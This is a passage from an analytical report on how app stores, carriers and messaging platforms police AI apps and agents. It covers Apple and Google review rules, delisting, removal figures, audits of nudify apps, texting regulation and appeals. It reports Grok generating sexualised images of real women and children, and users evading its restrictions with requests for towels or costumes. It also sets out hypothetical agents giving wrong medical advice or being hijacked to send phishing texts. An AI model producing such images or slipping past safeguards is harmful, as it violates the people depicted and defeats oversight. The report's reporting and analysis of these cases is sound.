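Apple also has commercial reasons to be strict. It earns commissions on App Store sales, and people who can make their own task manager by describing it have less reason to buy one there. Guideline 3.2.2(i) already prohibits apps from displaying other developers' apps in an interface similar to the App Store. Apple has also been adding AI features to Xcode, its own programming tool.

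The security argument explains the rule better. Guideline 2.5.2 applies to all apps, and Anything was bringing thousands of new apps into the store, where Apple could review them and collect commissions. Security explains less well why Apple blocked the browser version of Anything, since iPhone users can already open web apps in Safari and Apple recommends the open internet in its guidelines to developers who don't like its terms. Apple may have had another objection to that version, but it hasn't given one publicly.

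Developers are also wary of Apple's plans for agents. MacRumors reports that some hesitated to connect their apps to Siri, Apple's assistant, because they feared new commissions. Apple told some of them that it wouldn't charge at first but might later.

### What Apple has decided since

Apple still has no separate review rules for agents. Its main decision has been to let its own assistant operate other developers' apps. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, published around the start of November 2026, announced a preview in which any developer can connect an app to the new version of Siri. Developers use a system called App Intents to define actions that Siri can carry out, such as booking a reservation or placing an order. They can submit these integrations to the App Store starting in the spring, but Apple has not yet published the full terms and usage policies.

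Apple can review this approach more easily than an agent that can do anything its server allows. The clinic could define "book appointment" and "cancel appointment" as actions, and Apple could test both. Siri might still cancel the wrong appointment, but it couldn't use the app to issue a refund unless the clinic had defined that action. The drawback is that the clinic would have to rely on Siri to interpret its patients' requests correctly.

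On 6 December, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple had discussed an App Store for AI agents. *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents* (Levytam, 2026) describes one idea, in which downloading an iPhone app would automatically install a companion agent. *Apple Considers Dedicated App Store for Agentic AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Siri could then call on that agent, and that Apple has announced neither a store nor a date.

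Reactions to the idea have focused on Apple's business. MacDailyNews' *Apple weighs App Store for AI agents to protect core business* (2026) says it would preserve the existing App Store model, while MacRumors' *Apple Weighs an App Store for AI Agents* (2026) reports Gurman's criticism that Apple is stuck in old ways of thinking about software. The idea would also improve safety, because each agent would belong to a reviewed app and a known developer. But if an agent's model ran on the developer's server, Apple still couldn't see when the model changed.

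On the Mac, where people can install software from outside the store, Apple is relying more on permissions. Full Disk Access, a setting meant for backup programs, also exposes a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. Apple says that some developers use it in ways that put people at risk, and that the danger will grow as AI agents become more autonomous. It plans to require "very explicit user action" before an app gets this access. Unlike a one-time review, a permission continues to limit an agent after its model changes, but it doesn't protect a user who grants full access just to get an assistant working.

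### Google Play and autonomous actions

Google Play also holds developers responsible for what their AI apps generate. Its 2024 policy on AI-generated content covers apps such as chatbots and image generators. These apps must not produce material that Play prohibits, and they must let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Like spam reports, in-app reporting does little about wrong advice that a patient believes.

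QAwerk says Google added a rule in July 2026 on sharing personal data with AI companies, to match Apple's. Google also requires some new developers to run a closed test before releasing an app. Caddora's developer, who had a personal account, had to keep 12 people in a test for 14 days before a public release on Google Play. Two weeks of use could reveal faults that a short review would miss, if the testers use the agent as real customers would.

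Android's accessibility interface, designed for tools such as screen readers for blind people, lets an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps, which ordinary iPhone apps can't do. An agent with this access could text as its owner, outside the carriers' registration system. As of early 2026, Google Play's policy prohibited apps from using the interface to plan and carry out actions autonomously. This rule limits an agent's autonomy directly, whereas most of the carriers' and platforms' rules limit the volume or content of its messages or require consent.

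### Apps from outside Google's store

Android lets people install apps from outside Google Play, and Play's policies don't apply to those apps. In August 2025 Google announced that their developers would have to verify their identity too, by giving Google a legal name, address and contact details, and would have to register each app. Google-certified Android phones, which include most of those sold outside China, would then block apps from unverified developers.

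Google said it would start with Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expand to other countries from 2027. After developers objected, Google said in November 2025 that it would let experienced users accept the risk and install unverified apps. It also planned a simpler account for students and hobbyists.

Verification should make it harder for a developer Google has banned to return under another name. But like a carrier's brand registration, it identifies who is responsible for the software without testing what the software does. A verified developer could still distribute an agent that uses the accessibility interface to operate a user's other apps, and the main safeguard would be the user's decision whether to grant accessibility permission.

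## When app stores remove AI apps and when they do not

When Apple or Google finds that an app in its store breaks the rules, it can reject the next update, delist the app or close the developer's account. Delisting is the most visible penalty, but it mainly affects people who don't have the app yet.

### What delisting changes on a phone

Apple explained the effects of delisting in January 2025, when a US law forced it to remove TikTok and other ByteDance apps from its store. Installed copies stayed on people's phones, but users couldn't update them, reinstall them after deleting them, move them to a new phone, make in-app purchases or start new subscriptions. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 39 delisted ByteDance apps, which returned to the US store on 13 February.

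If Apple delisted the clinic's app on the same terms, the clinic would still have several ways to reach patients:

| | After delisting | What the clinic could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New patients | Can't get the app from the store | Send them to its website |
| Installed copies | Keep working | Keep the agent running on its server |
| Updates | Stop | Change the agent's model or instructions on the server |
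| Payments through Apple | No new purchases | Take payment on its website or at the front desk |
| Access through a browser | No change | Offer the same agent on a web page |

If Apple removed the app because the agent gave harmful advice about fasting, patients who already had the app could keep getting that advice until the clinic corrected the agent. Delisting would also block any correction that required a new version of the app. By Apple's weekly averages, about 98.5% of app updates install automatically, so an update can normally get a fix to almost everyone easily. This is a good reason to give an honest developer a short time to fix a fault before delisting the app.

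Installed copies are a bigger problem when the app's purpose is abusive. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, tested "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos, for *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). The apps kept working on the test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores. Google can disable a harmful app already on a phone through Play Protect, Android's malware scanner.

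Delisting probably hurts developers most when they depend on the store for new customers and payments. It hurts them much less when people can reach the same AI model through a popular website.

### What the removal figures count

Apple publishes more detailed figures than Google. These are for 2025:

| Apple's App Store, 2025 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 |
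| Submissions approved after rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed | 166,899 |
| Removals for fraud | 90,608 |
| Removals of outdated apps | 72,271 |
| Removals for sexual and pornographic content | 360 |
| Removals over user-generated content | 241 |

Apple therefore rejected 23.0% of submissions (2,093,244 divided by 9,100,620). The rate for 2024 was about 25%, based on AppleInsider's figures of 1.93 million rejections and 7.7 million submissions. These are shares of submissions, not of apps, so if Apple rejects the clinic's app three times and then approves it, the clinic adds four submissions and three rejections to the total. The totals also include updates. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) splits the rejections into over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates.

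The most common reason for rejection was "performance", which covers faults such as crashes, unfinished features and inaccurate store listings. Apple cited it 1,354,418 times, compared with 151,159 for safety. An AI app rejected for crashing would count under performance even if it had harmed no one.

Apple's app removals are also a poor measure of AI misconduct. Almost 98% are for fraud or because the app is outdated. Removals doubled from 82,509 in 2024, but Apple has no category for AI, so the rise may be unrelated to AI. Apple might class a nudify app as sexual content, or as fraud if the developer hid what it does. An agent that gives patients bad advice appears in the figures only if someone complains and Apple removes it.

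Apple also closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, citing fraud for 192,702 and export controls for the other 333. So if it closed any over an AI model's output, it must have counted them as fraud.

Google's nearest equivalent is its annual security review of Android and Google Play. Google said that in 2025 it stopped more than 1.75 million apps that violated its policies from reaching the store and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, down from 2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts in 2024. The drop may be because fewer bad developers tried or because Google caught fewer of them. Google does not give the total number of submissions, so readers can't calculate a rejection rate to compare with Apple's.

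### Grok and X in early 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available in its own app, on the web and inside the social network X. In early January 2026, X users repeatedly asked it to alter photos of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and it did. Some of the images showed children.

On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the heads of Apple and Google. Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026) reports that they wanted X and Grok removed from the stores until X had dealt with its policy violations. PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X* quotes their minimum demand, temporary removal during an investigation. The senators asked for a reply by 23 January.

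Apple and Google had defended their control over apps by arguing, in public and in court, that their stores were safer than direct downloads. U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* summarises the senators' letter as saying that doing nothing would undermine that argument and "make a mockery of your moderation practices". The senators also cited a report that the Grok app had produced more than 70 sexualised images of children since August, months before the scandal.

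Women's groups and other campaigners made the same demand as the senators. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and Indonesia blocked Grok. Apple and Google said little in public and kept both apps in their stores. X first limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of people to show them in revealing clothes.

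Apple had been doing more in private. In April, NBC News obtained Apple's reply to the senators, which iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* says neither side had published. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* gives this sequence:

1. After complaints and news coverage, Apple found that X and Grok both violated its guidelines. It told the developers to produce a plan for better content moderation.
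2. The developers submitted an update to Grok. Apple rejected it because the changes didn't go far enough.
3. They submitted new versions of both apps. Apple accepted X, but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After further changes, Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

No similar account of Google's dealings with X seems to have become public.

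Apple's threat may have helped, but it coincided with the investigations and the public outcry, so it is hard to say how much. In April NBC News reported far fewer sexualised images than in January, but it had still found dozens in the previous month. Some users had got around the restrictions by asking for towels, sports bras or skintight superhero costumes.

Apple put pressure on xAI by rejecting updates, which delayed other changes to the app and made the threat of removal more believable. But Grok makes its images on xAI's servers, so approving a version of the app couldn't guarantee how Grok would respond to requests a month later. In June, Apple added the demand for an improvement plan to guideline 1.2.

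Apple's and Google's app stores both still offered Grok in December 2026, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner who wants the stores to do more.

### Three audits of nudify apps

Both stores ban apps that undress people in photos. TTP tested how well they enforce the ban in January, April and October 2026.

For its January audit, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project searched each store for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list compiled by the broadcaster CNBC. Researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist, then asked each app to undress the woman or put her face on a naked body.

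Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, the April audit, examined whether the stores' own search functions led people to such apps. Android Authority (2026) reported the number in each store. In October the researchers posed as a 13-year-old boy, with two accounts in each store, one of them under parental controls. They tested the first 15 results for each of 14 search terms. The information about removals during that audit comes from 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守* (2026), a Taiwanese report of the Guardian's coverage.

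| Audit | Found on Google Play | Found on Apple's store | Removed by Google | Removed by Apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 55 | 47 | 31 | 28 |
| April | 20 | 18 | 7 | 15 |
| October | 135 across both stores | 135 across both stores | 6 during the audit | 25 during the audit |

The January lists overlapped and together contained 64 different apps. Apple removed 60% of the apps on its list and Google 56%. (TTP counted 27 removals by Apple, one fewer than Apple did.) The gap was much wider in April, when Apple removed 83% and Google 35%.

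Removing the reported apps didn't solve the problem. The stores took down 59 listings after the January audit, but in April, less than three months later, TTP could still find 38 by searching. It found 135 apps in October, but that search included much broader terms, such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", so the increase doesn't mean that the problem more than tripled. The totals also don't show how many apps had come back under new names after an earlier removal.

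Blocking search terms had a similar weakness. By October both stores returned nothing for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" or "deepfake", but the researchers found apps through more innocent terms. Parental controls didn't solve the problem either, because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. With the controls on, the researchers could still download 24 nudify apps with the Apple account and 51 with the Google account. One face-swap app, whose icon showed a sex act, was rated for ages four and over.

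TTP's definition was broad. In January it counted apps that could put a woman in a bikini as well as those that could show her naked. But it used only free features, so it could have missed tools behind a paywall.

The money involved is also easy to overstate. TTP says the 135 apps in the October audit had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Sherman describes the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's revenue, but it is the apps' total revenue. The stores keep up to 30% of that, or at most about $1.2 billion. The apps averaged 41 million downloads each, which suggests that the list included popular photo and video editors. Much of those editors' income probably came from people who never used them to undress anyone in an image.

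Enforcement is harder because the same app can have both ordinary uses and a serious fault. A clothes try-on app from the Polish developer Bizo Mobile produced a nude picture, blurred it with a warning and then let the user tap to see it. After TTP contacted the developer, it released a fix for Android the same day and said the iPhone version needed more work. Another app, WonderSnap, showed a woman topless on Android but would not do so on an iPhone. A store that tested only one version could easily have misjudged the other.

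Many removals followed outside pressure. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters concerning 13 apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). A day later, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported that Apple had removed several apps. In November, Apple removed 19 more that hid undressing tools behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The WIRED investigation of apps that changed after review had exposed them.

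Apple seems to find some of these apps without help. MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026) reports Apple's statement that it had removed 28 of the apps in the October audit before it received TTP's findings. Apple also said that it acted immediately against the others that broke its rules, and that the researchers had used older software without its latest parental controls. Apple was responding to new letters from the same three senators, who questioned whether the stores could recognise repeat offenders and monitor apps after approving them (quoted in U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026).

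### Do large developers get gentler treatment?

In January, Apple removed 28 little-known apps but left X and Grok in its store, even though it privately concluded that month that both were breaking its rules. TTP found that a search for "nudify" in Apple's store returned Grok as the first result after an advertisement.

However, Apple also gave some smaller developers a second chance. It told CNBC that it had warned the developers of other apps on TTP's list that it would remove their apps if they didn't fix the violations, which is similar to what it told xAI.

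The apps also differed in purpose. Bodiva, an iPhone app with about 10,000 downloads, had a ready-made option that undressed the woman in TTP's test picture with one tap. Few people would lose anything worthwhile if it disappeared. Removing X would have cut off new users who wanted to read the news or talk to friends, and Kraakman thought this kind of harm to innocent people should count against using a gatekeeper. That defence is weaker for Grok's own app, which had fewer uses unrelated to the chatbot and took longer to satisfy Apple.

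A large audience doesn't always protect an app from removal. In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr, a large blogging network, after child sexual abuse material got past Tumblr's filters. The app returned the following month. In August 2020 Apple and Google both removed the game Fortnite within hours after its developer, Epic Games, added a way to pay that avoided their commissions. The Fortnite case suggests that the stores can act very quickly when a violation is clear and threatens their income.

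Apple says it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review. Google says it investigates violations it learns of and takes "swift action". Neither statement explains whether a developer's size affects how many warnings it gets. Apple's older rules left it wide discretion because they banned content that was "just plain creepy". In October, three days after TTP asked for comment, Apple announced an explicit ban on apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery, which should make unequal treatment easier to spot.

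A fair test would compare how long small and large developers' apps stayed in the store after being reported for the same violation. The stores have the dates needed for this but haven't published them. On the existing evidence, large developers probably get more time and more private discussion, though it isn't clear how much of the difference is favouritism. If a major company's agent breaks the rules, a store seems more likely to reject the app's updates than to remove it suddenly.

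### Has a store ever acted on what an agent did?

Grok and the nudify apps got into trouble for the images they produced. There is apparently no public case of Apple or Google removing an app because an AI agent took a harmful action, such as deleting a user's files or sending messages without permission. Apple's dispute with AI coding apps comes closest, but Apple objected to how those apps ran new code, not to anything an agent had done to a user.

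One possible reason is that agents in store apps have had few opportunities to do serious harm, because Apple and Google limit how much one app can control others. Another is that the stores may not hear about the harm that does occur. A passenger whose agent books the wrong flight is more likely to complain to the airline than to Apple.

An agent's actions are also harder to check than images. TTP could upload a picture, type a request and show Apple the result, and Apple could repeat the test. If the clinic's agent cancels the wrong patient's appointment, the mistake may depend on that day's calendar, an ambiguous message and whichever model was running, so a reviewer who tries the app a week later may see it work perfectly. A log of the agent's actions would help, but the clinic would hold it, and Apple would have to know something had gone wrong before asking to see it.

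## Appeals, disclosure and government influence

When a gatekeeper blocks the clinic, the clinic needs to find out why, fix the problem and get its service back. Few US rules govern how gatekeepers handle this, so the procedure depends on the channel.

| | US carrier | WhatsApp | Apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and reasons | Optional; usually an error code | Meta names the policy it says the business violated | Apple explains how the app breaks its guidelines |
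| Who hears the appeal | The carrier, or a contractor that blocks texts for it | Meta | Apple; its App Review Board considers closed accounts |
| Time limit | None | Apparently none published | None published |
| Success rate | Unpublished | Apparently unpublished | 1.6% for removed apps and 4.9% for closed accounts in 2025 |

### What a blocked sender learns

Carriers promise the least. Under section 7 of CTIA's principles, a provider that blocks unwanted texts "may notify" the sender, as far as this is practical and fits its anti-spam methods. If one provider suspends another, notice "might" follow, depending on the circumstances. CTIA does ask providers to offer a point of contact for customers who can show that their messages were submitted but never reached the recipient's phone.

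The FCC required such a contact point in March 2023 but left out most of what would make it an appeal process. A carrier only has to consider complaints from senders with documented, objective evidence of blocking, because CTIA had warned that spammers would otherwise flood it with bogus claims. One group of commenters wanted carriers to resolve disputes within six hours, but the FCC set no deadline, saying it had no information about what would be reasonable.

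It also declined to require notices, reasoning that carriers already sent adequate ones. The evidence included a system of about 2,000 error codes, with messages such as "Failed because of analytics blocking by carriers". From that message, the clinic can learn that a filter blocked its text, but not whether a link, a phrase or a patient's complaint triggered the filter. The clinic should still have its agent's harness save these codes, since they may be the only evidence it can offer.

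State Voices told the FCC in its comments that providers may suspend a sender if recipients report more than 0.1% of its texts as spam. A small sender, such as a clinic that sends 900 texts a day, could therefore be suspended over a single report.

The clinic would be better off if the FCC itself ordered the blocking, because its Enforcement Bureau has to justify the order. The regulations in the eCFR also require the Bureau to publish the order and name a contact the number's owner can use to dispute it.

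On WhatsApp, Meta itself decides whether to unlock an account on appeal. A clinic that depends on WhatsApp can't predict how long a review will take, so it should have another way to send urgent reminders.

### What Apple's appeal figures show

Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals in 2025 and restored 423 apps. The success rate was about the same in 2024, with 421 apps restored from 26,224 appeals, according to AppleInsider. Developers whose accounts Apple had closed did somewhat better in 2025, winning 499 of 10,127 appeals.

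Apple explains the low rate by saying that most of these appeals come from developers it removed for fraud or illegal activity. That is plausible, but the rate would also be low if Apple rarely reconsidered its decisions. Apple doesn't break appeals down by type of violation in its report, so the clinic can't infer much about its own chances of winning an appeal if Apple removed its app over bad medical advice.

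Apple gives more detail about complaints under an EU regulation on how platforms treat businesses. It received 211 such complaints between July 2020 and July 2025 and reversed 22 decisions, or about 10%, according to its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*. In the most recent year, it took just under four days on average to process a complaint. The 10% rate isn't directly comparable with the 1.6%, because some of these developers had not yet lost their accounts, and the few who complained may have had unusually good cases.

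In 17 of the 22 reversals, the developer had supplied more information, fixed a fault, settled a dispute or submitted an improvement plan. The other five followed investigations that found evidence in the developer's favour. The clinic would probably do better to show Apple what it has changed about its agent than to argue that Apple has misread the guidelines.

### Verizon and the NARAL texts

A carrier can refuse texts that aren't spam. In 2007 NARAL Pro-Choice America, an abortion rights group, wanted to let people sign up for its updates by texting a five-digit number. RCR Wireless explains that organisations applied for these numbers through a CTIA programme, which gave carriers a list that they typically approved. Verizon turned NARAL down, saying it didn't accept programmes promoting causes that some users might find "controversial or unsavory", according to ABA Journal's *Verizon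 Does About Face on Abortion-Rights Campaign*.

The New York Times reported Verizon's refusal to carry NARAL's text-message programme, and Verizon reversed the decision the next day. In CBS News' *Verizon U-Turns, OKs Pro Choice TXT MSG*, Verizon's spokesman blamed a "dusty internal policy" that the company wrote, before it had good spam filters, to block anonymous hate messages and protect children from adult material. NARAL's president, Nancy Keenan, objected that Verizon's customers should decide for themselves which texts to receive. Other leading carriers had already accepted the programme.

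NARAL's texts would have gone only to people who asked for them, so consent was not an obstacle. NARAL got the decision against it reversed in a day because it was a well-known group with a story that a national newspaper wanted to print. A clinic whose appointment reminders weren't reaching patients probably couldn't do the same.

### Why US carriers may refuse texts

In December 2007 the advocacy group Public Knowledge and others asked the FCC to regulate texting as a common carrier service, like phone calls, which would have required carriers to serve customers without unreasonable discrimination. Twilio made a similar request in 2015. The FCC rejected both in December 2018 and ruled that texting was an "information service", which is exempt from common carrier duties.

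The FCC's *Petitions for Declaratory Ruling on Regulatory Status of Wireless Messaging Service* (2019) gives the legal argument:

1. An information service lets people store, retrieve or transform information. The network stores a text when the recipient's phone is off, splits long texts and compresses photos.
2. Customers can't buy the transmission without these functions, so the FCC must classify the whole product together.
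3. Texting also falls outside a separate category of mobile services that must be common carriers, because it can't reach everyone on the phone network. There were still 58 million landlines in 2016, and most couldn't receive texts.

Twilio replied that carriers offer customers only the ability to send and receive messages of their own choosing, and that storage and processing are extras. Public Knowledge argued that texting relays people's words without changing them. The FCC instead compared texting to email, which also stores messages and which it already treated as an information service.

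On policy, the FCC argued that common carrier rules would "open the floodgates" to spam, because they generally allow phone companies to block calls only in specific circumstances. Americans had received about 30 billion robocalls in the previous year. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, said he stood with consumers against those "trying to bombard them with spam", according to Axios' *FCC ruling gives wireless providers more power to block messages* (2018). Commissioner Brendan Carr said the ruling put texting on the same footing as WhatsApp and Snapchat. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly said it would help texting compete with those apps, according to Next TV's *FCC Classifies Text Messaging as Information Service*.

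Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel cast the only vote against the FCC's ruling that texting is an information service. CommLawBlog's *FCC Classifies Texting as an Information Service* (2019) quotes her objection that the ruling gave consumers "no new ability to prevent robotexts" and let carriers block and censor messages. The Office of Sen. Ron Wyden (2018) cited the NARAL case and warned that carriers could also block texts to favour their own services.

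Rosenworcel was right that carriers could already block spam, but Twilio's proposal might have put that practice in doubt, so the ruling did protect a useful practice. The FCC's reassurance about mistaken blocking is less convincing. It argued that carriers wouldn't block wanted texts because they would lose customers, but a patient who never receives a reminder may not know that her carrier blocked it. The FCC also pointed to the Federal Trade Commission and antitrust law as remedies for abuse, but neither would get a blocked reminder to the patient on time.

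The rules for phone calls suggest a middle way. The FCC lets carriers block suspicious call patterns, but they must apply their analysis in a non-discriminatory and competitively neutral way. In 2023 the FCC declined to set such standards for texts, so its rules apparently wouldn't stop a carrier from refusing all texts written by AI models, if it could identify them.

The ruling covers ordinary texts and picture messages. Kelley Drye's *After a 10-Year Proceeding, the FCC Classifies Wireless Messaging* notes that the FCC expected to treat RCS the same way. A request to reconsider the ruling was still pending in March 2023.

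### What EU law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives a blocked business more rights, at least on the services it covers:

1. **Reasons.** A platform that removes content or suspends an account must state the facts and the rule behind its decision, and whether it used automated tools.
2. **Internal complaint.** The business has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision to software alone.
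3. **Outside dispute settlement.** The business can go to an independent certified body, which should normally decide within 90 days. The decision isn't binding, but if the business wins, the platform pays the body's fees.

The act covers app stores, and Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) gives the App Store's figures. The act doesn't impose these duties on a phone network that only transmits texts. Private WhatsApp chats also fall outside the platform rules, although in January 2026 the European Commission brought WhatsApp's public Channels feature under the act's strictest tier. A clinic in Dublin could therefore take a dispute with Apple over a removed app to an outside body, but probably couldn't do the same with Meta over a blocked business number.

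Public reporting is another benefit. PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* cites Apple's August 2026 report under the act, which lists 687 content moderators and an average of 153 million monthly EU users for the App Store. Apple doesn't have to publish such figures in the US.

Apple's 211 complaints fall under an older regulation, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. It covers services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as app stores and online marketplaces. It's less clear whether it covers WhatsApp's business API. A platform that restricts a business must give its reasons, and it must give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether, with exceptions for legal obligations and repeated violations. It must also name mediators who can help settle disputes.

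In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing this regulation, with a transitional period for some provisions, because newer laws overlap with much of it. The proposal didn't change the complaint rules in the Digital Services Act. A deployer who wants to rely on the 30 days' notice should first check that it still applies.

### Age checks in app stores

Governments can also use gatekeepers to enforce policies of their own. Four US states have passed laws requiring app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it. The law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) gives their status as of June 2026:

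| State | Effective date | Enforcement and rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | In force since 28 May 2026, pending an appeal | The attorney general enforces the law |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | The attorney general can set rules for age checks |
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Only private lawsuits can enforce the law |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | The attorney general will enforce the law |

California's law makes operating system providers, rather than app stores, collect users' ages and pass them on, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy 2026* (2026).

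In Texas, a 16-year-old patient now needs a parent's consent to download the clinic's app, though she can still text the same agent without consent. The developer must also tell the store about any "significant change" so the store can ask the parent again. Utah's law counts new advertisements or in-app purchases as significant, but not routine changes to the screen design. Switching the agent to another model might qualify if it meant a material change to the privacy policy, but probably not if it only changed the agent's answers.

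A district court blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect. One concern the National Law Review listed was that minors would need a parent's consent to download apps. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit then allowed the law to take effect during the appeal. On 6 July 2026 Justice Samuel Alito refused to intervene, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026).

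The challengers, an industry association and a student group, say the law restricts access to protected speech, including news and educational material. Texas says that without the law, a child can agree to "invasions of the child's privacy" and see any kind of content without a parent knowing. Alito's one-sentence orders didn't settle which side is right.

Utah's law is harder to challenge before it takes effect. KSL's *Why America's biggest companies gave up the fight* reports that the same industry association dropped its lawsuit after confirming that the government couldn't enforce the law. The association therefore had no state official to sue, so the app stores may have to wait until a parent sues them to challenge the law.

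### Removals under government pressure

Critics of the app stores have a stronger complaint when officials get an app removed without using a law. On 2 October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of US immigration officers, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Officials said the app put officers in danger. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, compared it to the speed trap warnings in navigation apps. Apple and Google also removed some similar apps, though Google said the Justice Department hadn't contacted it.

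These removals seem to be missing from Apple's figures on government demands. Apple reports removing apps 39 times in the US in 2025 because of government demands, and all of them were ByteDance apps. It presumably counted ICEBlock as a violation of its own guidelines. Anyone using Apple's total to measure government influence would therefore miss a removal for which the attorney general publicly took credit.

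Russia's formal demands for Apple to remove apps have risen sharply. Apple removed 1,213 apps at the request of Russia's internet regulator in 2025, up from 171 in 2024 and 12 in 2023 (Meduza, *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025*, 2026). Russia accounted for 59% of the 2,045 apps that Apple removed at governments' demand worldwide in 2025. Apple removes these apps only in the country that made the demand.

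AI apps can also attract government attention. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, because it sent German users' data to China. Unlike an official who phones a company privately, she had to give a legal reason, which the companies could assess and DeepSeek could dispute.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that government officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into doing so on the government's behalf. Aaron sued several federal officials in December 2025, but not Apple, which isn't bound by the First Amendment and can choose what it sells. Coercion is hard to distinguish from persuasion when a company wants good relations with the government, because it may comply before anyone makes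 a threat.

### What a harmed patient can do

If an AI agent wrongly texts a patient that she needn't fast before a blood test, and she has to repeat the test, her carrier offers her very little recourse. CTIA says consumers should be able to report unwanted messages, but its section on redress covers only senders whose texts a provider has blocked. She can report the text by forwarding it to 7726, but she may never hear the outcome.

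A patient who gets wrong advice about fasting from a clinic's AI agent can report the agent to Apple if she used the clinic's app, or to Meta if she used WhatsApp. Either company can act against the clinic, but her report doesn't entitle her to compensation or to an explanation from the clinic. In the EU, someone who reports illegal content to an app store can challenge the store's decision to leave it up. This right would help the patient less than it would help a woman who finds an app that makes fake nude images of her, because wrong advice about fasting usually isn't illegal content.

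Her main claim is against the clinic. If the clinic texted her without the consent that federal law requires, she may also be able to sue for at least $500 per text, whether or not the advice was right.

A gatekeeper could help a victim most when she doesn't know who harmed her. If a fraudster's agent poses as a clinic, the gatekeeper's registration record may contain the only real name or payment details connected to the agent. CTIA's principles give the victim no right to see that record, so she would probably need the police or a court to get it.

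### Acting quickly and fairly

Carriers, messaging platforms and app stores often have to act against an agent before they can be sure it has done anything wrong. If a clinic's agent has been hijacked and is sending phishing texts, a carrier that waited to hear from the clinic before suspending it would let more patients lose money. But a mistaken suspension also does harm, especially when it stops the clinic's reminders and patients miss their appointments.

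The Digital Services Act suggests that fair procedure doesn't have to slow the first response. A platform can remove content immediately, as long as it gives its reasons at the same time and considers any complaint afterwards. It doesn't have to explain removals of deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which avoids teaching spammers how to get around its filters.

US carriers could adopt most of this voluntarily. They could suspend a suspicious campaign at once, name the rule it seems to have broken and have a person decide the appeal by a fixed deadline. Six hours may be too short for a dispute over consent records, but a few days seems reasonable, since Apple handles its EU complaints in about four days.

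The strongest reason for caution about appeals is that a spammer's AI agent could write thousands of plausible ones, so it makes sense for carriers to require documented evidence. A small refundable fee might also help if it didn't deter honest businesses.

Carriers could also make their mistakes less harmful by blocking only some of a sender's texts. If the clinic's agent starts inventing discounts, the carrier could block the agent's texts and still deliver prewritten appointment reminders. Carriers can't easily tell the two kinds of text apart now, because 10DLC registration doesn't record which texts an AI model writes. The clinic could help by registering separate campaigns for its reminders and its agent, each with its own phone number.

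## When the gatekeeper offers a rival assistant

A gatekeeper that offers its own assistant has an extra reason to block competing agents. Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, and in October 2025 it decided to keep other companies' assistants out. Within eight months, competition authorities in Italy, Brazil and the EU had ordered Meta to let those assistants back in.

### The October 2025 terms

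Meta announced the new terms for WhatsApp's business API on 15 October 2025. They apply to "AI Providers", which include developers of language models and general-purpose assistants. Dataconomy's *Meta bans AI chatbots using WhatsApp Business API* (2025) reproduces the key clause, which bars these providers from using the API to offer their technology when it is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" available. Meta decides what counts as primary "in its sole discretion".

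The clause still allows businesses to use AI for customer service. The clinic can run its agent on an OpenAI model because patients write to the clinic about their care and the AI only helps to answer them. But OpenAI can't offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact, even if the same model would write the replies. Some businesses are harder to classify. A wedding planning service whose only planner is an AI agent could be selling either planning or AI, and the terms let Meta decide which.

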